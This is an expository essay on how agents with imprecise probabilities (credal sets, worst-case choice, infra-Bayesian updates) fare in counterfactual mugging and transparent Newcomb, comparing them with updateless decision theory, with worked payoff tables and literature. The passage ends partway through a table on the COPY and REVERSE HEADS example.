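# Counterfactual mugging and transparent Newcomb for agents with imprecise probabilities

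## The two problems, updateless choice and worst-case choice

Counterfactual mugging and transparent Newcomb are two thought experiments in decision theory. Both feature a predictor, usually called Omega, that can work out what the agent would do in a given situation and hands out money accordingly. In both, the behaviour that earns the most when judged beforehand looks like a needless loss once the agent has seen its situation. Agents that settle on a whole plan in advance therefore choose differently from agents that decide afresh at each step.

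The usual treatments give the agent a single probability for every event. Some economists, statisticians and AI researchers also study agents that hold a set of probability distributions and pick the option whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. Working out how such an agent fares against Omega starts with the two problems and their payoffs. Utility equals the amount of money throughout, so 200 is twice as good as 100.

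### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009) set out the first problem in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for 100, and nothing else changes whether or not the agent pays. If it lands heads, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid on tails, and gives it 10,000 if so and nothing if not. The agent knows that Omega is honest and predicts perfectly. A commenter on the post pointed to an earlier, related problem due to Joshua Von Korff, whose ideas the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described in 2007.

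A policy is a rule fixing what the agent does after every possible observation. Here the agent has only one choice to make, on tails, so there are two policies. Before the toss their values are

$$V(\text{pay}) = \tfrac12(-100) + \tfrac12(10{,}000) = 4{,}950, \qquad V(\text{refuse}) = 0.$$

After the coin lands tails, the agent compares −100 for paying with 0 for refusing, so refusing is better. The agent's preferences are the same in both calculations, but the second leaves out the heads branch because the agent now knows that the coin did not land heads.

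Nesov rules out several easy reasons to pay. The agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so it had no chance to sign a contract with a third party to forfeit 1,000 if it ever refused, which would have made paying the cheaper option even on tails. The deal is unique, so paying buys no reputation with Omega. In a postscript, Nesov asks the reader to suppose that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds of quantum mechanics, so that no sizeable population of luckier counterparts collects the 10,000. Paying is therefore a sure loss of 100, and its benefit exists only in a branch that did not occur.

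The readers who answered the post split along these lines. One defender of paying suggested imagining the other outcome, in which Omega announces that it would have given you 10,000 but found that you would have refused to pay. Anyone hearing that would wish to have been a payer, and being a payer means paying when asked. A sceptic replied that the two outcomes are no longer equally likely, since the coin has landed and there will be no second toss. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about which moment's probabilities should govern the choice.

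### Transparent Newcomb

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces an open box containing a small sum and a closed box that may contain a large sum. The agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor has filled the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit this variant to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006).

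The usual sums are 1,000 and 1,000,000, but smaller ones are easier to compute with. Here, box A holds 1, and box B visibly holds either 100 or nothing. The predictor fills B if and only if the agent would take only B after seeing that it is full.

The predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing box B full, and it uses this forecast even when it then leaves B empty. So an agent that sees B empty and takes both boxes has not shown the forecast to be wrong.

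The agent sees that B is either empty or full, and then takes either both boxes or only B, which gives four policies. Each policy is named by its act when B is empty, followed by its act when B is full, so "two/one" means taking both boxes if B is empty and only B if it is full.

| Policy (on empty/on full) | Box B | What the agent takes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| one/one | full | B only | 100 |
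| one/two | empty | B only | 0 |
| two/one | full | B only | 100 |
| two/two | empty | both | 1 |

Nothing here is random, so each policy's value is its payoff. The two policies that take one box on seeing B full earn 100, and the other two earn at most 1. An agent who sees B full sees 101 available for taking both boxes and 100 for taking one. But no policy in the table earns 101, because an agent disposed to take both boxes when B is full never sees B full.

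The two best policies, one/one and two/one, tie because they differ only in what the agent does when B is empty, and B is never empty under either policy. Judging policies from the start therefore determines what the agent should do when it sees B full, but not when it sees B empty.

The exact filling rule matters. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, a post on the same four policies, calls two/one the "conformist" and one/two the "rebel", and considers a predictor whose job is less well specified. If that predictor tries to forecast what the agent will in fact do, given the box it will see, the conformist makes either forecast true, because it takes one box when B is full and two when B is empty, while the rebel makes either forecast false. The post therefore needs a default for these cases. Drescher's rule needs none, because it depends only on what the agent would do on seeing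 B full. The predictor fills B for the conformist, who would take one box, and leaves it empty for the rebel, who would take two.

### Choosing a policy before observing

The valuations above are natural for someone deciding which kind of agent to build. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) turned them into a rule for the agent itself. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai's post appeared on 13 August 2009, five months after Nesov's, and the name "updateless decision theory" (UDT) came later.

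Dai models the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. The agent treats the world as another program, or a list of candidate programs, that may call S at various points. It considers how those programs would run under each output S could return on X, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. It never deletes the programs that its input seems to rule out. It can ignore one of them only if that program neither calls S on X nor depends on S's answer in any other way, because the program then contributes the same amount to every option.

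The mugging is Dai's first example, with the sides of the coin swapped so that Omega asks for money on heads. The agent begins with $100. If S returns "give $100" on heads and the predictor is perfect, the agent ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If S returns a refusal, the agent ends with $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, the same as in Nesov's sum, and the agent calculates it with the request for money already among its inputs.

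Dai's first version chose the best output for the input the agent received, and treated the agent's outputs on other inputs as something to form beliefs about. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the flaw in this with an example. An experimenter shows the agent how a coin landed, and the agent picks $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have picked had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two picks differ. An agent using the first version may pick $10 if it expects its counterpart to pick $10. Dai later fixed this by having the agent choose the entire mapping from inputs to outputs at once, so it always gets $20.

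McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the repaired version, UDT1.1, in a few lines. Let f be a mapping from inputs to outputs, E a complete history of how all the candidate programs run, U(E) its utility, and M(f, E) the probability that this history would result if the agent implemented f. The agent computes

$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E),$$

finds the mapping f\* with the highest value, and on receiving any input X returns f\*(X). The first step uses no input at all. What the agent observes serves only to look up the act in a plan that it would have made anyway. This is what UDT means from here on: follow the policy that looks best from the prior, the agent's probabilities before any observation.

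The function M must specify what the rest of the world would be like if the agent's policy were f, including what a predictor would have predicted. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) treats this as a second ingredient of UDT, separate from the choice among policies, and reports that nobody had a fully satisfactory account of it. An agent could choose among whole policies and still see no reason to pay if it assumed that Omega's prediction would stay the same when its policy changed. The two problems here avoid the general difficulty because their statements fix what the predictor does for each policy. Representing that dependence in an agent's hypotheses is a separate problem, which will cause difficulties later.

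Updateless choice is older than UDT. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to David Gauthier in 1994 and to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in 2004, and they mention a similar proposal by Christopher Meacham from 2010. They contrast choosing a policy with computing the best available act given an observation. The two methods usually agree. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the policy chooser does better when the methods differ, because it can always adopt the policy of acting as if it had updated, whereas an agent that updates cannot always imitate the best policy.

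Causal decision theory (weigh what your act would bring about) and evidential decision theory (weigh what your act would be evidence for) both evaluate single acts after the observation. With a closed box B, the usual sums and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an evidential agent values one-boxing at 990,000 and two-boxing at 11,000, because its choice is strong evidence about the contents. Once it sees the million in a transparent box, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that, in front of a full box, both kinds of agent value two-boxing at 1,001,000 and one-boxing at 1,000,000. (The evidential calculation assumes that the agent gives two-boxing some probability above zero beforehand.) Both therefore take two boxes, and the predictor foresees this, so in practice both find box B empty.

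In the mugging, too, both agents refuse when Omega asks. Both would commit to paying if they could do so early enough, but their deadlines differ. According to LessWrong, the evidential agent will commit at any time before it learns how the coin fell. The causal agent will commit only before Omega has examined it, because afterwards it regards the prediction as a fact that its choice cannot affect. However, even causal reasoning gives an agent a reason to pay if it thinks it might be Omega's simulation, since its answer may then bring about the 10,000. The standard analysis sets that possibility aside.

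Not everyone accepts the updateless verdicts. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that an agent facing two transparent boxes should take both, since that guarantees the extra money. Schwarz grants that one-boxers mostly leave richer but still considers them irrational. On this view, the problem rewards a disposition to choose badly. Soares and Fallenstein's claim that policy choosers do better cannot settle the dispute, because "better" there means better as judged by the prior. The best policy by that measure can't do worse than acting on updated beliefs, which is itself one of the available policies, but Schwarz rejects the measure. Whoever is right, the updateless values remain a well-defined benchmark, and one can ask whether another kind of agent reaches them without first deciding that it should.

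### Sets of probabilities and the worst-case rule

All of this depends heavily on the prior, as can be seen from "No-mega", a rival predictor that another commenter on Nesov's post invented. No-mega never asks for anything. It pays 10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega and nothing to those that would have paid. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. With Nesov's amounts, a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. Nesov replied, fairly, that the problem stipulates Omega. But an agent outside a thought experiment has no such stipulation, and it is hard to see what evidence would let it determine whether p is 0.1 or 0.5.

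An agent with imprecise probabilities does not pretend to know. It represents its beliefs by a credal set, a closed convex set C of probability distributions. "Convex" means that if the set contains two distributions it also contains every weighted average of them. "Closed" means that it includes its own boundary, so that a worst member exists. The worst-case rule, or maximin, then assigns each policy f the lowest expected utility that any member of the set gives it,

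$$\underline{V}(f) = \min_{P \in C}\, \mathbb{E}_P[U(f)],$$

and has the agent choose the policy for which this number is highest. When a single unknown probability ranges over an interval and the expected utility is a straight-line function of it, the minimum always lies at one end, so only the two endpoints need checking.

An urn example from Daniel Ellsberg (1961) illustrates the rule. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A ticket pays 100 if a ball drawn at random has a colour printed on the ticket. The chance of red is 1/3. The chance of black, q, could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the credal set contains a distribution for each value.

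| Ticket | Expected payoff | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| red | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| black | 100q | 0 |
| red or yellow | 100(1 − q) | 33.3 |
| black or yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The worst-case agent prefers red to black, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, as do many people offered these tickets. No single probability q for black can produce both preferences, since the first requires q below 1/3 and the second requires q above 1/3. These people seem to be avoiding bets whose odds they do not know, and a set of distributions can represent this behavior.

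An agent may hold a set because of plain ignorance of this sort, or because of limits on what it can model. The world may be too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe in full, although the agent has good grounds for believing some regularity (every third ball is red, say) and no view about the rest. The natural way to represent such partial knowledge is the set of all distributions that respect the regularity. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice due to Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, builds on this second reason. Choosing by the worst case guarantees that, if the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected payoff is at least the worst-case value. But the agent can forgo a lot of expected value this way. It would sell a ticket on black for 1, even though the ticket might be worth as much as 66.7.

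The urn also shows that the moment of choice can matter for such an agent even without a predictor. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent receives a black ticket or a yellow one. Its chance of winning is then half of q plus half of (2/3 − q), which is 1/3 whatever q is, so the arrangement is worth 33.3 in the worst case, even though either ticket alone is worth 0. If the agent gets the black ticket and someone then offers 10 for that ticket, an agent that considers only its present position accepts. Before the toss, a plan to sell whichever ticket turned up was worth 10, and a plan to keep it was worth 33.3. The agent has abandoned the better plan, much as the refuser does when Omega asks for its 100.

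The question is whether planning for the worst case over a set of probabilities still gives the updateless answers, which are to pay Omega on tails and to leave the 1 in box A. If the credal set contains just one distribution, maximin is ordinary expected utility. An agent that applies it to whole policies, and correctly models the predictor's response to each, gets 4,950 from the mugging and 100 from the boxes. With a larger set, there are more ways to differ from UDT. The agent may update its set when it observes something, its description of the predictor may leave out the link to its own policy, and different policies may have different worst-case distributions.

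## Agents that condition every probability on what they see

The usual way to update a credal set is to condition each distribution in it on what the agent observes. The agent drops any distribution that gave the observation probability zero, updates the rest by Bayes' rule, and applies the worst-case rule to the resulting set. It then ignores payoffs in branches that did not occur, so it refuses to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging and takes both boxes in transparent Newcomb.

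### Both problems, worked

Suppose the agent is sure that the coin is fair and that Omega predicts perfectly, but is unsure about other things, such as the colours in Ellsberg's urn. Its credal set C has many members, and all of them give tails a probability of 1/2. Before the toss, every member values the policy of paying at 4,950 and the policy of refusing at 0, so the worst-case rule favours paying. After tails, every member puts all its probability on tails, and

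$$\min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[U(\text{pay}) \mid \text{tails}] = -100, \qquad \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[U(\text{refuse}) \mid \text{tails}] = 0.$$

The agent refuses to pay. The size and shape of C make no difference, because the problem fixes both payoffs once the coin has landed tails. Doubt about the coin would change the value of the plan, but the agent would still refuse after seeing tails.

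The result is the same in transparent Newcomb. If the agent sees that box B is full, taking both boxes has an expected payoff of 101 under every probability function in its set, and taking only B has 100. If it sees that B is empty, the payoffs are 1 and 0, again under every function. The agent therefore takes both boxes whatever it sees. Omega foresees this and leaves B empty, so the agent earns 1, while a one-boxer would have earned 100.

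An agent that is certain of its own two-boxing policy and of Omega's accuracy gives "B is full" a probability of zero under every distribution in its set, so no distribution is left after it updates on seeing B full. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, mention one remedy, using conditional probabilities that are defined even for events of probability zero. The agent could also leave a small chance that it is a one-boxer. Either way, it reaches the same verdict, because it can see 1 in one box and 100 in the other and knows what each act pays.

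The verdict also doesn't depend on the worst-case rule. Imprecise probability theory has several rules for choice, which can disagree. In an example from Troffaes (2024, *Decisions*), a firm can buy machinery, use overtime or do nothing, and demand will rise with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Expected profit ranges from 350 to 404 with machinery and from 360 to 396 with overtime, and is 370 if the firm does nothing. The worst-case rule selects doing nothing, while a best-case rule selects machinery. Maximality, a more permissive rule, rejects an option only if some other option beats it under every distribution, so it keeps all three.

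Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare the worst-case rule with maximality and with E-admissibility, which keeps the options that are best under at least one distribution. These rules diverge because the distributions rank the options differently, but all three exclude an option if another has higher expected utility under every distribution in a closed convex set. They therefore exclude paying after tails, because refusing is better under every distribution, and taking one box when B is full, because taking both is.

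### One precise probability is enough

An agent with a single fair-coin distribution also plans to pay and then refuses, so imprecision cannot be the cause of the reversal. This seems to contradict Grünwald and Halpern, who write that a plan and a later choice cannot come apart in this way when a single distribution represents the agent's uncertainty. Their result is correct for the problems they study, in which the agent's loss depends only on the state of the world and the act it performs. Write x for the observation, Y for the unknown state, and f(x) for the act that policy f prescribes after x. Then

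$$\mathbb{E}[U(f)] = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbb{E}[u(Y, f(x)) \mid x].$$

Each term of the sum depends on the act for only one observation x, so the best plan contains the best act for each term. This is the act a conditioning agent would choose on seeing x.

In the mugging, the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails:

$$V(f) = \tfrac12\,u(\text{tails}, f(\text{tails})) + \tfrac12\,u(\text{heads}, f(\text{tails})).$$

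Paying contributes −50 through the first term and +5,000 through the second. After the coin lands tails, the conditioning agent considers only the first term.

In transparent Newcomb, the agent's policy changes the probability of what it observes. Box B is certain to be full if the agent would take one box on seeing it full, and certain not to be if the agent would take two. The conditioning agent compares 101 for two boxes with 100 for one, as if both policies were equally likely to lead to a full box.

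Most work on imprecise probability sets such cases aside by assuming that states of the world do not depend on acts. Blackwell (2023), in *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles*, uses an example from the philosopher James Joyce to show what goes wrong without that assumption. A man offers to "protect" your parked car for $10, and people who refuse find their windshields smashed, which costs $400. Whether or not the windshield is going to break, refusing saves $10. Yet refusing is a mistake, because it gets the windshield broken.

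Blackwell's remedy is to evaluate each act with the probabilities the agent would have if it supposed that it performs that act. In the extortion case, paying then costs about $10 and refusing about $400. This fixes the extortion case but doesn't change the result in the mugging. After tails, the agent still gets −100 if it supposes that it pays and 0 if it supposes that it refuses. To get the updateless answer, it would have to suppose a whole policy and evaluate it with the probabilities it had before the toss.

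### Reversals that come from the set

Sets of probabilities also produce reversals without a predictor, as when the agent sold its black ticket for 10. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, an agent sees a number X and must then guess another number Y, where each is 0 or 1. It loses 1 if it guesses wrong. The agent knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3 but not how X is related to Y, so its set contains every joint distribution that gives Y = 1 that probability.

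Before the agent sees X, always guessing 1 has an expected loss of 1/3 under every distribution, and no plan has a better worst case. After it sees X, whatever the value, the conditional probability that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, so either definite guess has a worst-case loss of 1. Guessing at random with equal chances gives the lowest worst-case expected loss, which is 1/2. The agent could have foreseen this before looking. Statisticians call this widening of the range after an observation "dilation". It cannot happen to an agent with one joint distribution, though such an agent can still refuse to pay in the mugging.

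Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by imagining a bookie who chooses a distribution from the set in order to hurt the agent. The original plan is the best reply if the bookie must choose before X appears, but the random guess is best if the bookie sees X first and can pick the worst distribution for each value separately. On this account the two choices are consistent because they are replies in different games, and an agent facing the bookie who chooses early should keep to its plan after seeing X.

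That is a good reason to keep some plans, but not to pay Omega. When the set contains one distribution, the bookie has nothing to choose, so the two games are the same. Grünwald and Halpern note that conditioning is then right, as it is when payoffs depend only on the state and the act.

### Rectangular sets

Economists who want plans and acts to agree have often restricted the sets of probability distributions that an agent may hold. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, require the set to be "rectangular". A rectangular set contains every distribution that combines one member's probabilities for the possible observations with conditional probabilities taken from any members, possibly a different one for each observation. The worst case for a whole plan then consists of the worst cases after each observation, so an agent that reasons backwards from its last choice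 arrives at a plan that was also optimal at the start. Grünwald and Halpern prove this for every loss function of the kind they consider.

Ellsberg's urn illustrates the drawback of the restriction. Epstein and Schneider replace black and yellow with blue and green, and let the chance of blue lie anywhere between 1/6 and 1/2. The agent learns whether the ball is green, then bets on "blue or green" or on "red or green" for a prize of 100. Both bets win if the ball is green, so the choice matters only if it is not. The worst-case values are as follows.

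| Stage and set | Blue or green | Red or green |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw, original set | 66.7 | 50 |
| After "not green", each member conditioned | 33.3 | 40 |
| Before the draw, smallest rectangular set containing the original | 44.4 | 50 |

With the original set, the agent plans to bet on blue or green and then switches to red. Enlarging the set until it is rectangular removes the switch, but only by making the agent favour red or green from the start, even though it knows that exactly two thirds of the balls are blue or green. Epstein and Schneider concede that consistency is problematic here. They defend rectangular sets for settings where people naturally form beliefs one step at a time, such as a random walk whose next step has an uncertain probability.

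Rectangularity does not help with the mugging. A set with a single member is always rectangular, because recombining the parts of one distribution gives back the same distribution. The set containing only the fair-coin distribution therefore meets the condition, and the agent still plans to pay and then refuses.

The refuser is also consistent by Epstein and Schneider's definition. Under their consistency axiom, if one option is at least as good as another after every possible observation, it must be at least as good beforehand. Paying is better than refusing if the coin lands heads and worse if it lands tails, so the axiom doesn't apply. Under another of their axioms, preferences after an observation depend only on what can still happen, so the agent can't give any weight to the 10,000 once tails has come up.

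In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) develop a similar condition for agents that follow a smoother criterion than the worst case. But the problem in counterfactual mugging arises even without ambiguity, so a condition on how the agent represents ambiguity cannot fix it.

### Updates that depend on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, instead change the update and let the agent keep its original set of distributions and its Ellsberg preferences. The agent conditions only some of those distributions, and which ones depends on the plan it made and the options it had.

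Roughly, the agent looks for distributions under which its planned act is still best after the observation, and builds its updated set around one of them. In the urn above, the agent planned to bet on blue or green. After "not green", this bet is still best under the distributions that make blue at least as likely as red. These give blue a chance between 1/3 and 1/2 before the draw. If the agent conditions only these distributions on "not green", the chance of blue rises to between 1/2 and 3/5. A bet on blue is then worth 50 in the worst case and a bet on red 40, so the agent carries out its plan.

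If the two bets had been on red alone and blue alone, the agent would have planned to bet on red, which is worth 33.3, while blue is worth 16.7. It would then have kept the distributions that make red at least as likely as blue. So the agent's updated beliefs depend on its earlier plan as well as on what it observes. Hanany and Klibanoff show that no rule of their kind can avoid this dependence in general.

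An agent with such flexible beliefs still refuses to pay Omega, whichever distributions it selects, because every distribution conditioned on tails gives tails a probability of 1, which makes paying worth −100 and refusing 0. Maximum-likelihood updating, an older rule that conditions only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability, has the same result. No rule that changes only the agent's beliefs about the branch it is in can make it pay. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends their approach to other preferences that are averse to ambiguity and to some based on regret, but a single fair coin involves no ambiguity.

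Their definition of consistency does not require payment either. It considers only alternatives to a plan that have the same results as the plan when the observed event does not occur. On heads, a plan to pay brings 10,000 and a plan to refuse brings 0, so the definition does not consider refusing. Refusing on tails and still collecting 10,000 on heads would qualify, but Omega makes that impossible. If it were possible, the agent would have planned to do it.

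Hanany and Klibanoff have a sensible reason for this restriction. Suppose a bettor divides a fixed budget among bets on several events. When one of the events occurs, the bettor will wish they had staked everything on it, and that wish is not inconsistent. After tails, the agent that planned to pay Omega is in much the same position as a bettor who has lost, except that the bettor has already handed over the stake and the agent can still keep its 100.

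### Keeping to the plan

The agent could instead keep its updated beliefs and do what it planned. Philosophers such as Edward McClennen and David Gauthier have defended this as "resolute choice". A resolute agent carries out its plan even when doing so no longer serves its desires. Hanany and Klibanoff see their work as close in spirit to McClennen's and to that of the economist Mark Machina. Machina argued that if an agent's preferences cannot be split up event by event, its later preferences should depend on more than the event it has observed. In the mugging, it is the payoffs that cannot be split up, since the money the agent gets on heads depends on what it would do on tails.

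A resolute agent pays if it planned to pay, and its plan depends on how it valued each policy. If it included Omega's response to each policy, it valued paying at 4,950, so it hands over its 100. If it instead treated Omega's gift as the same amount g under either policy, it valued paying at g/2 − 50 and refusing at g/2, so it planned to refuse and does.

Transparent Newcomb gives the same result. If the agent assumes that B is full with a fixed probability r, always taking both boxes is worth 1 + 100r, while taking only B when it is full and both boxes otherwise is worth 1 + 99r. The agent therefore plans to take both boxes, and does so. Resoluteness produces the updateless acts only if the agent's hypotheses already connect the predictor to the agent's policy.

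A rule about keeping one's plans doesn't apply to Nesov's agent, which first hears of the game on tails and so never adopted a plan. UDT is stronger than resoluteness because it applies even to an agent that never considered the matter beforehand. An agent with a credal set can follow UDT too, by using its initial set to apply the worst-case rule to whole policies. If it also takes into account Omega's response to each policy, and the coin is fair and the predictor perfect, it pays on tails and takes only the full box.

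In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfectly rational agents never have imprecise probabilities, and his argument challenges all such plan-keeping. Someone offers you two bets in quick succession on a proposition H, say, that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if it is false. Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if it is false. Together they guarantee a gain of 5, so Elga holds that no rational agent who knows in advance that both bets will be offered will reject both.

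Suppose that your probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. By itself, Bet A has a worst-case value of −5 and Bet B one of −7.5, so an agent that applies the worst-case rule to each bet in isolation turns both down. (An agent that evaluates plans for the whole sequence accepts both, since 5 for certain beats every other plan.)

One possible repair is to require anyone who rejects Bet A to plan to accept Bet B, and then to do so. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Sally might face Bet B after rejecting Bet A, or she might face Bet B alone. Her beliefs about the rain and the monetary consequences of each choice are the same in both situations. Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to choose differently in them. Elga finds a bare rule against breaking plans about as plausible as a rule against breaking mirrors. Elga also endorses Michael Bratman's objection,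 which adapts the old complaint that rule utilitarians worship rules.

This reasoning also supports refusing to pay Omega. On tails, paying costs 100 whether or not the agent once planned to pay. Elga limits the argument to bets on matters that the agent regards as independent of its choice, so he does not directly address cases with a predictor. But a refuser relies on the same central premise, that only the consequences still open to the agent can matter. Elga's remedy of holding precise probabilities would not change the refusal, because an agent with a precise probability of 1/2 for tails also refuses.

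In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler replies that Elga's argument from the two bets falls short of discrediting imprecise probabilities. The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld distinguishes problems in which the agent picks a whole plan at once from those in which it chooses step by step, and Elga reports that Seidenfeld's theory does not forbid rejecting both bets. Seidenfeld had earlier answered a remark that only a coward would refuse both sides of a bet at favourable odds by saying that "cowards may be rational". Applied to the mugging, his distinction implies that the agent should pay if it is choosing a plan and refuse if it is choosing an act on tails. This describes the conflict accurately, but it doesn't give the agent on tails a reason to pay.

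### The case for refusing

Many people regard refusing as correct because paying on tails is a sure loss under every distribution in the agent's set. If Omega asked for 9,000 instead of 100, the policy of paying would still have an expected value of (10,000 − 9,000)/2 = 500 before the toss, so the updateless agent would hand over 9,000 on tails and get nothing for it. The refuser can fairly ask why its probabilities from before the toss should govern a choice it makes with better information.

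Conditioning also has a more formal defence in a result from Peter Walley's 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, which Grünwald and Halpern report. Walley ranks one plan above another only if it does at least as well under every distribution in the set, and leaves other pairs unranked. Under this ordering, conditioning is the only correct way to update. In the guessing problem, always guessing 1 ranks above guessing at random before the agent sees X, but the two are unranked afterwards, so the agent loses a preference without acquiring the opposite one. In the mugging, every distribution favours paying before the toss and refusing after tails, so the ordering reverses. Someone who adopts this ordering to avoid the problems that sets of distributions cause must still decide whether refusing is a mistake.

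Critics of refusing to pay point out that, before Omega makes its prediction, an agent that knows it would refuse should be willing to give up almost 4,950 for a device that forced it to pay. Such an agent may also want to avoid information. Hanany and Klibanoff note that information can have negative value unless an agent's acts are consistent with its plans. For example, if box B were closed and Omega filled it for agents that take only that box, an evidential agent would take one box and earn 100. With the box open it earns 1, so it would give up as much as 99 to keep the box closed.

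The refuser can accept all of this. Buying the device is sensible when it raises the chance of a prize, but it doesn't follow that an agent without the device should behave as though it had one. The disagreement is over whether money in a branch that did not occur can count in favour of an act, and holding many distributions does not settle it. To pay after updating, an agent must carry forward the 5,000 that heads contributed to the plan's value. Ordinary conditioning discards that amount, while the infra-Bayesian update records it in the offset.

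## Counterfactual mugging under the infra-Bayesian update

An infra-Bayesian agent can pay Omega, whether it plans before the coin toss or chooses after seeing tails. It refuses unless it has both the offset, which preserves the value of the heads branch after the coin has landed tails, and Nirvana, which ties Omega's prediction to what the agent does.

Kosoy and Appel introduced the offset because they wanted an update rule under which a worst-case agent's later judgements would agree with its earlier ones (Diffractor and Vanessa, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*; Diffractor is Appel's username). If one way of continuing looks better than another after an observation, the policy containing it should also have looked better at the start. Representing problems like Omega's was a separate goal. adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, remarks that agreement with UDT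 simply follows from planning for the worst case. That is fair for the offset, but Kosoy and Appel introduced Nirvana specifically to capture the problems that UDT handles.

### A measure with an offset

Ordinary conditioning rescales every distribution in the set so that its probabilities again add up to 1. This discards the payoff that the agent could expect in the branches that did not occur, as well as how well each distribution predicted the observation. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, the two count equally afterwards.

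To keep both, the agent replaces each distribution with a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, which are complete sequences of acts and observations, λ is a weight of at least 0, and b is the offset. Kosoy and Appel call such a pair an "affine measure". If f gives the payoff of each history, the pair assigns the value

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b,$$

and the worst-case value V(f) is the lowest such number over the agent's set. Before the agent has observed anything, every weight can be 1 and every offset 0, and the set is then an ordinary credal set.

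Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent of this kind and write its update compactly. Let L equal 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and let g be the payoff function for the histories that the observation rules out. Normally g is just the agent's own payoff function. Each pair then changes as follows:

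$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\longmapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big).$$

The first entry is the measure restricted to the histories that fit the observation. It is not scaled back up, so a distribution that gave the observation a probability of 0.01 keeps a total weight of 0.01. The second entry is the offset plus the expected payoff of the removed histories.

Finally, the agent renormalises. It subtracts one constant from all the offsets and divides all the weights and offsets by another, choosing the constants so that a payoff of 0 everywhere has a worst-case value of 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere has a worst-case value of 1. The constants are the same for every pair in the set, so this step does not affect how the agent ranks its options. If (f, g) stands for receiving f on the histories that fit and g on the others, the updated value is

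$$V_L(f) = \frac{V(f,g) - V(0,g)}{V(1,g) - V(0,g)}.$$

A small example shows both parts of the update. Suppose distribution A gave the observation probability 0.5, distribution B gave it 0.01, and the agent would have received 0.6 had it observed anything else. The agent must now choose between act x, which yields 1 if A is right and 0 if B is right, and act y, which yields 0.1 if A is right and 1 if B is right. After ordinary conditioning, the worst case is 0 for x and 0.1 for y, so the agent picks y.

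Under the infra-Bayesian update, the offsets are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for A and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 for B. Before renormalisation, x is worth 0.8 under A and 0.594 under B, while y is worth 0.35 under A and 0.604 under B. The agent picks x because its worst case is 0.594, compared with 0.35 for y. This situation was very unlikely under B, so the choice between x and y changes the total under B by only 0.01.

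Using the weights without the offsets would have been worse. Any act's value under B would be at most 0.01, so B would usually be the worst case because it had assigned the observation a low probability.

For an agent with a single distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule because the ruled-out histories contribute the same amount to every term of the fraction and cancel, leaving the ordinary conditional expectation. Aryal and colleagues checked this on their agent in four problems in which it repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown odds. When it started with a single measure containing the same hypotheses as a standard Bayesian agent, the two agents' results were identical.

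So the offset makes no difference to an agent that has a single distribution and whose payoffs depend only on the state and its act, but it matters when the members of the set disagree about the value of what did not happen.

### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

Diffractor and Vanessa explain why the offset is needed with an example that involves no predictor. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then says "heads" or "tails". It does not know which of two environments it is in and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it receives 1 if its word matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads" if the coin landed heads, and 0.5 whatever it says if the coin landed tails.

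The agent has four policies, named here by what it says on heads, followed by what it says on tails.

| Policy (on heads/on tails) | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tails"/"tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads"/"tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
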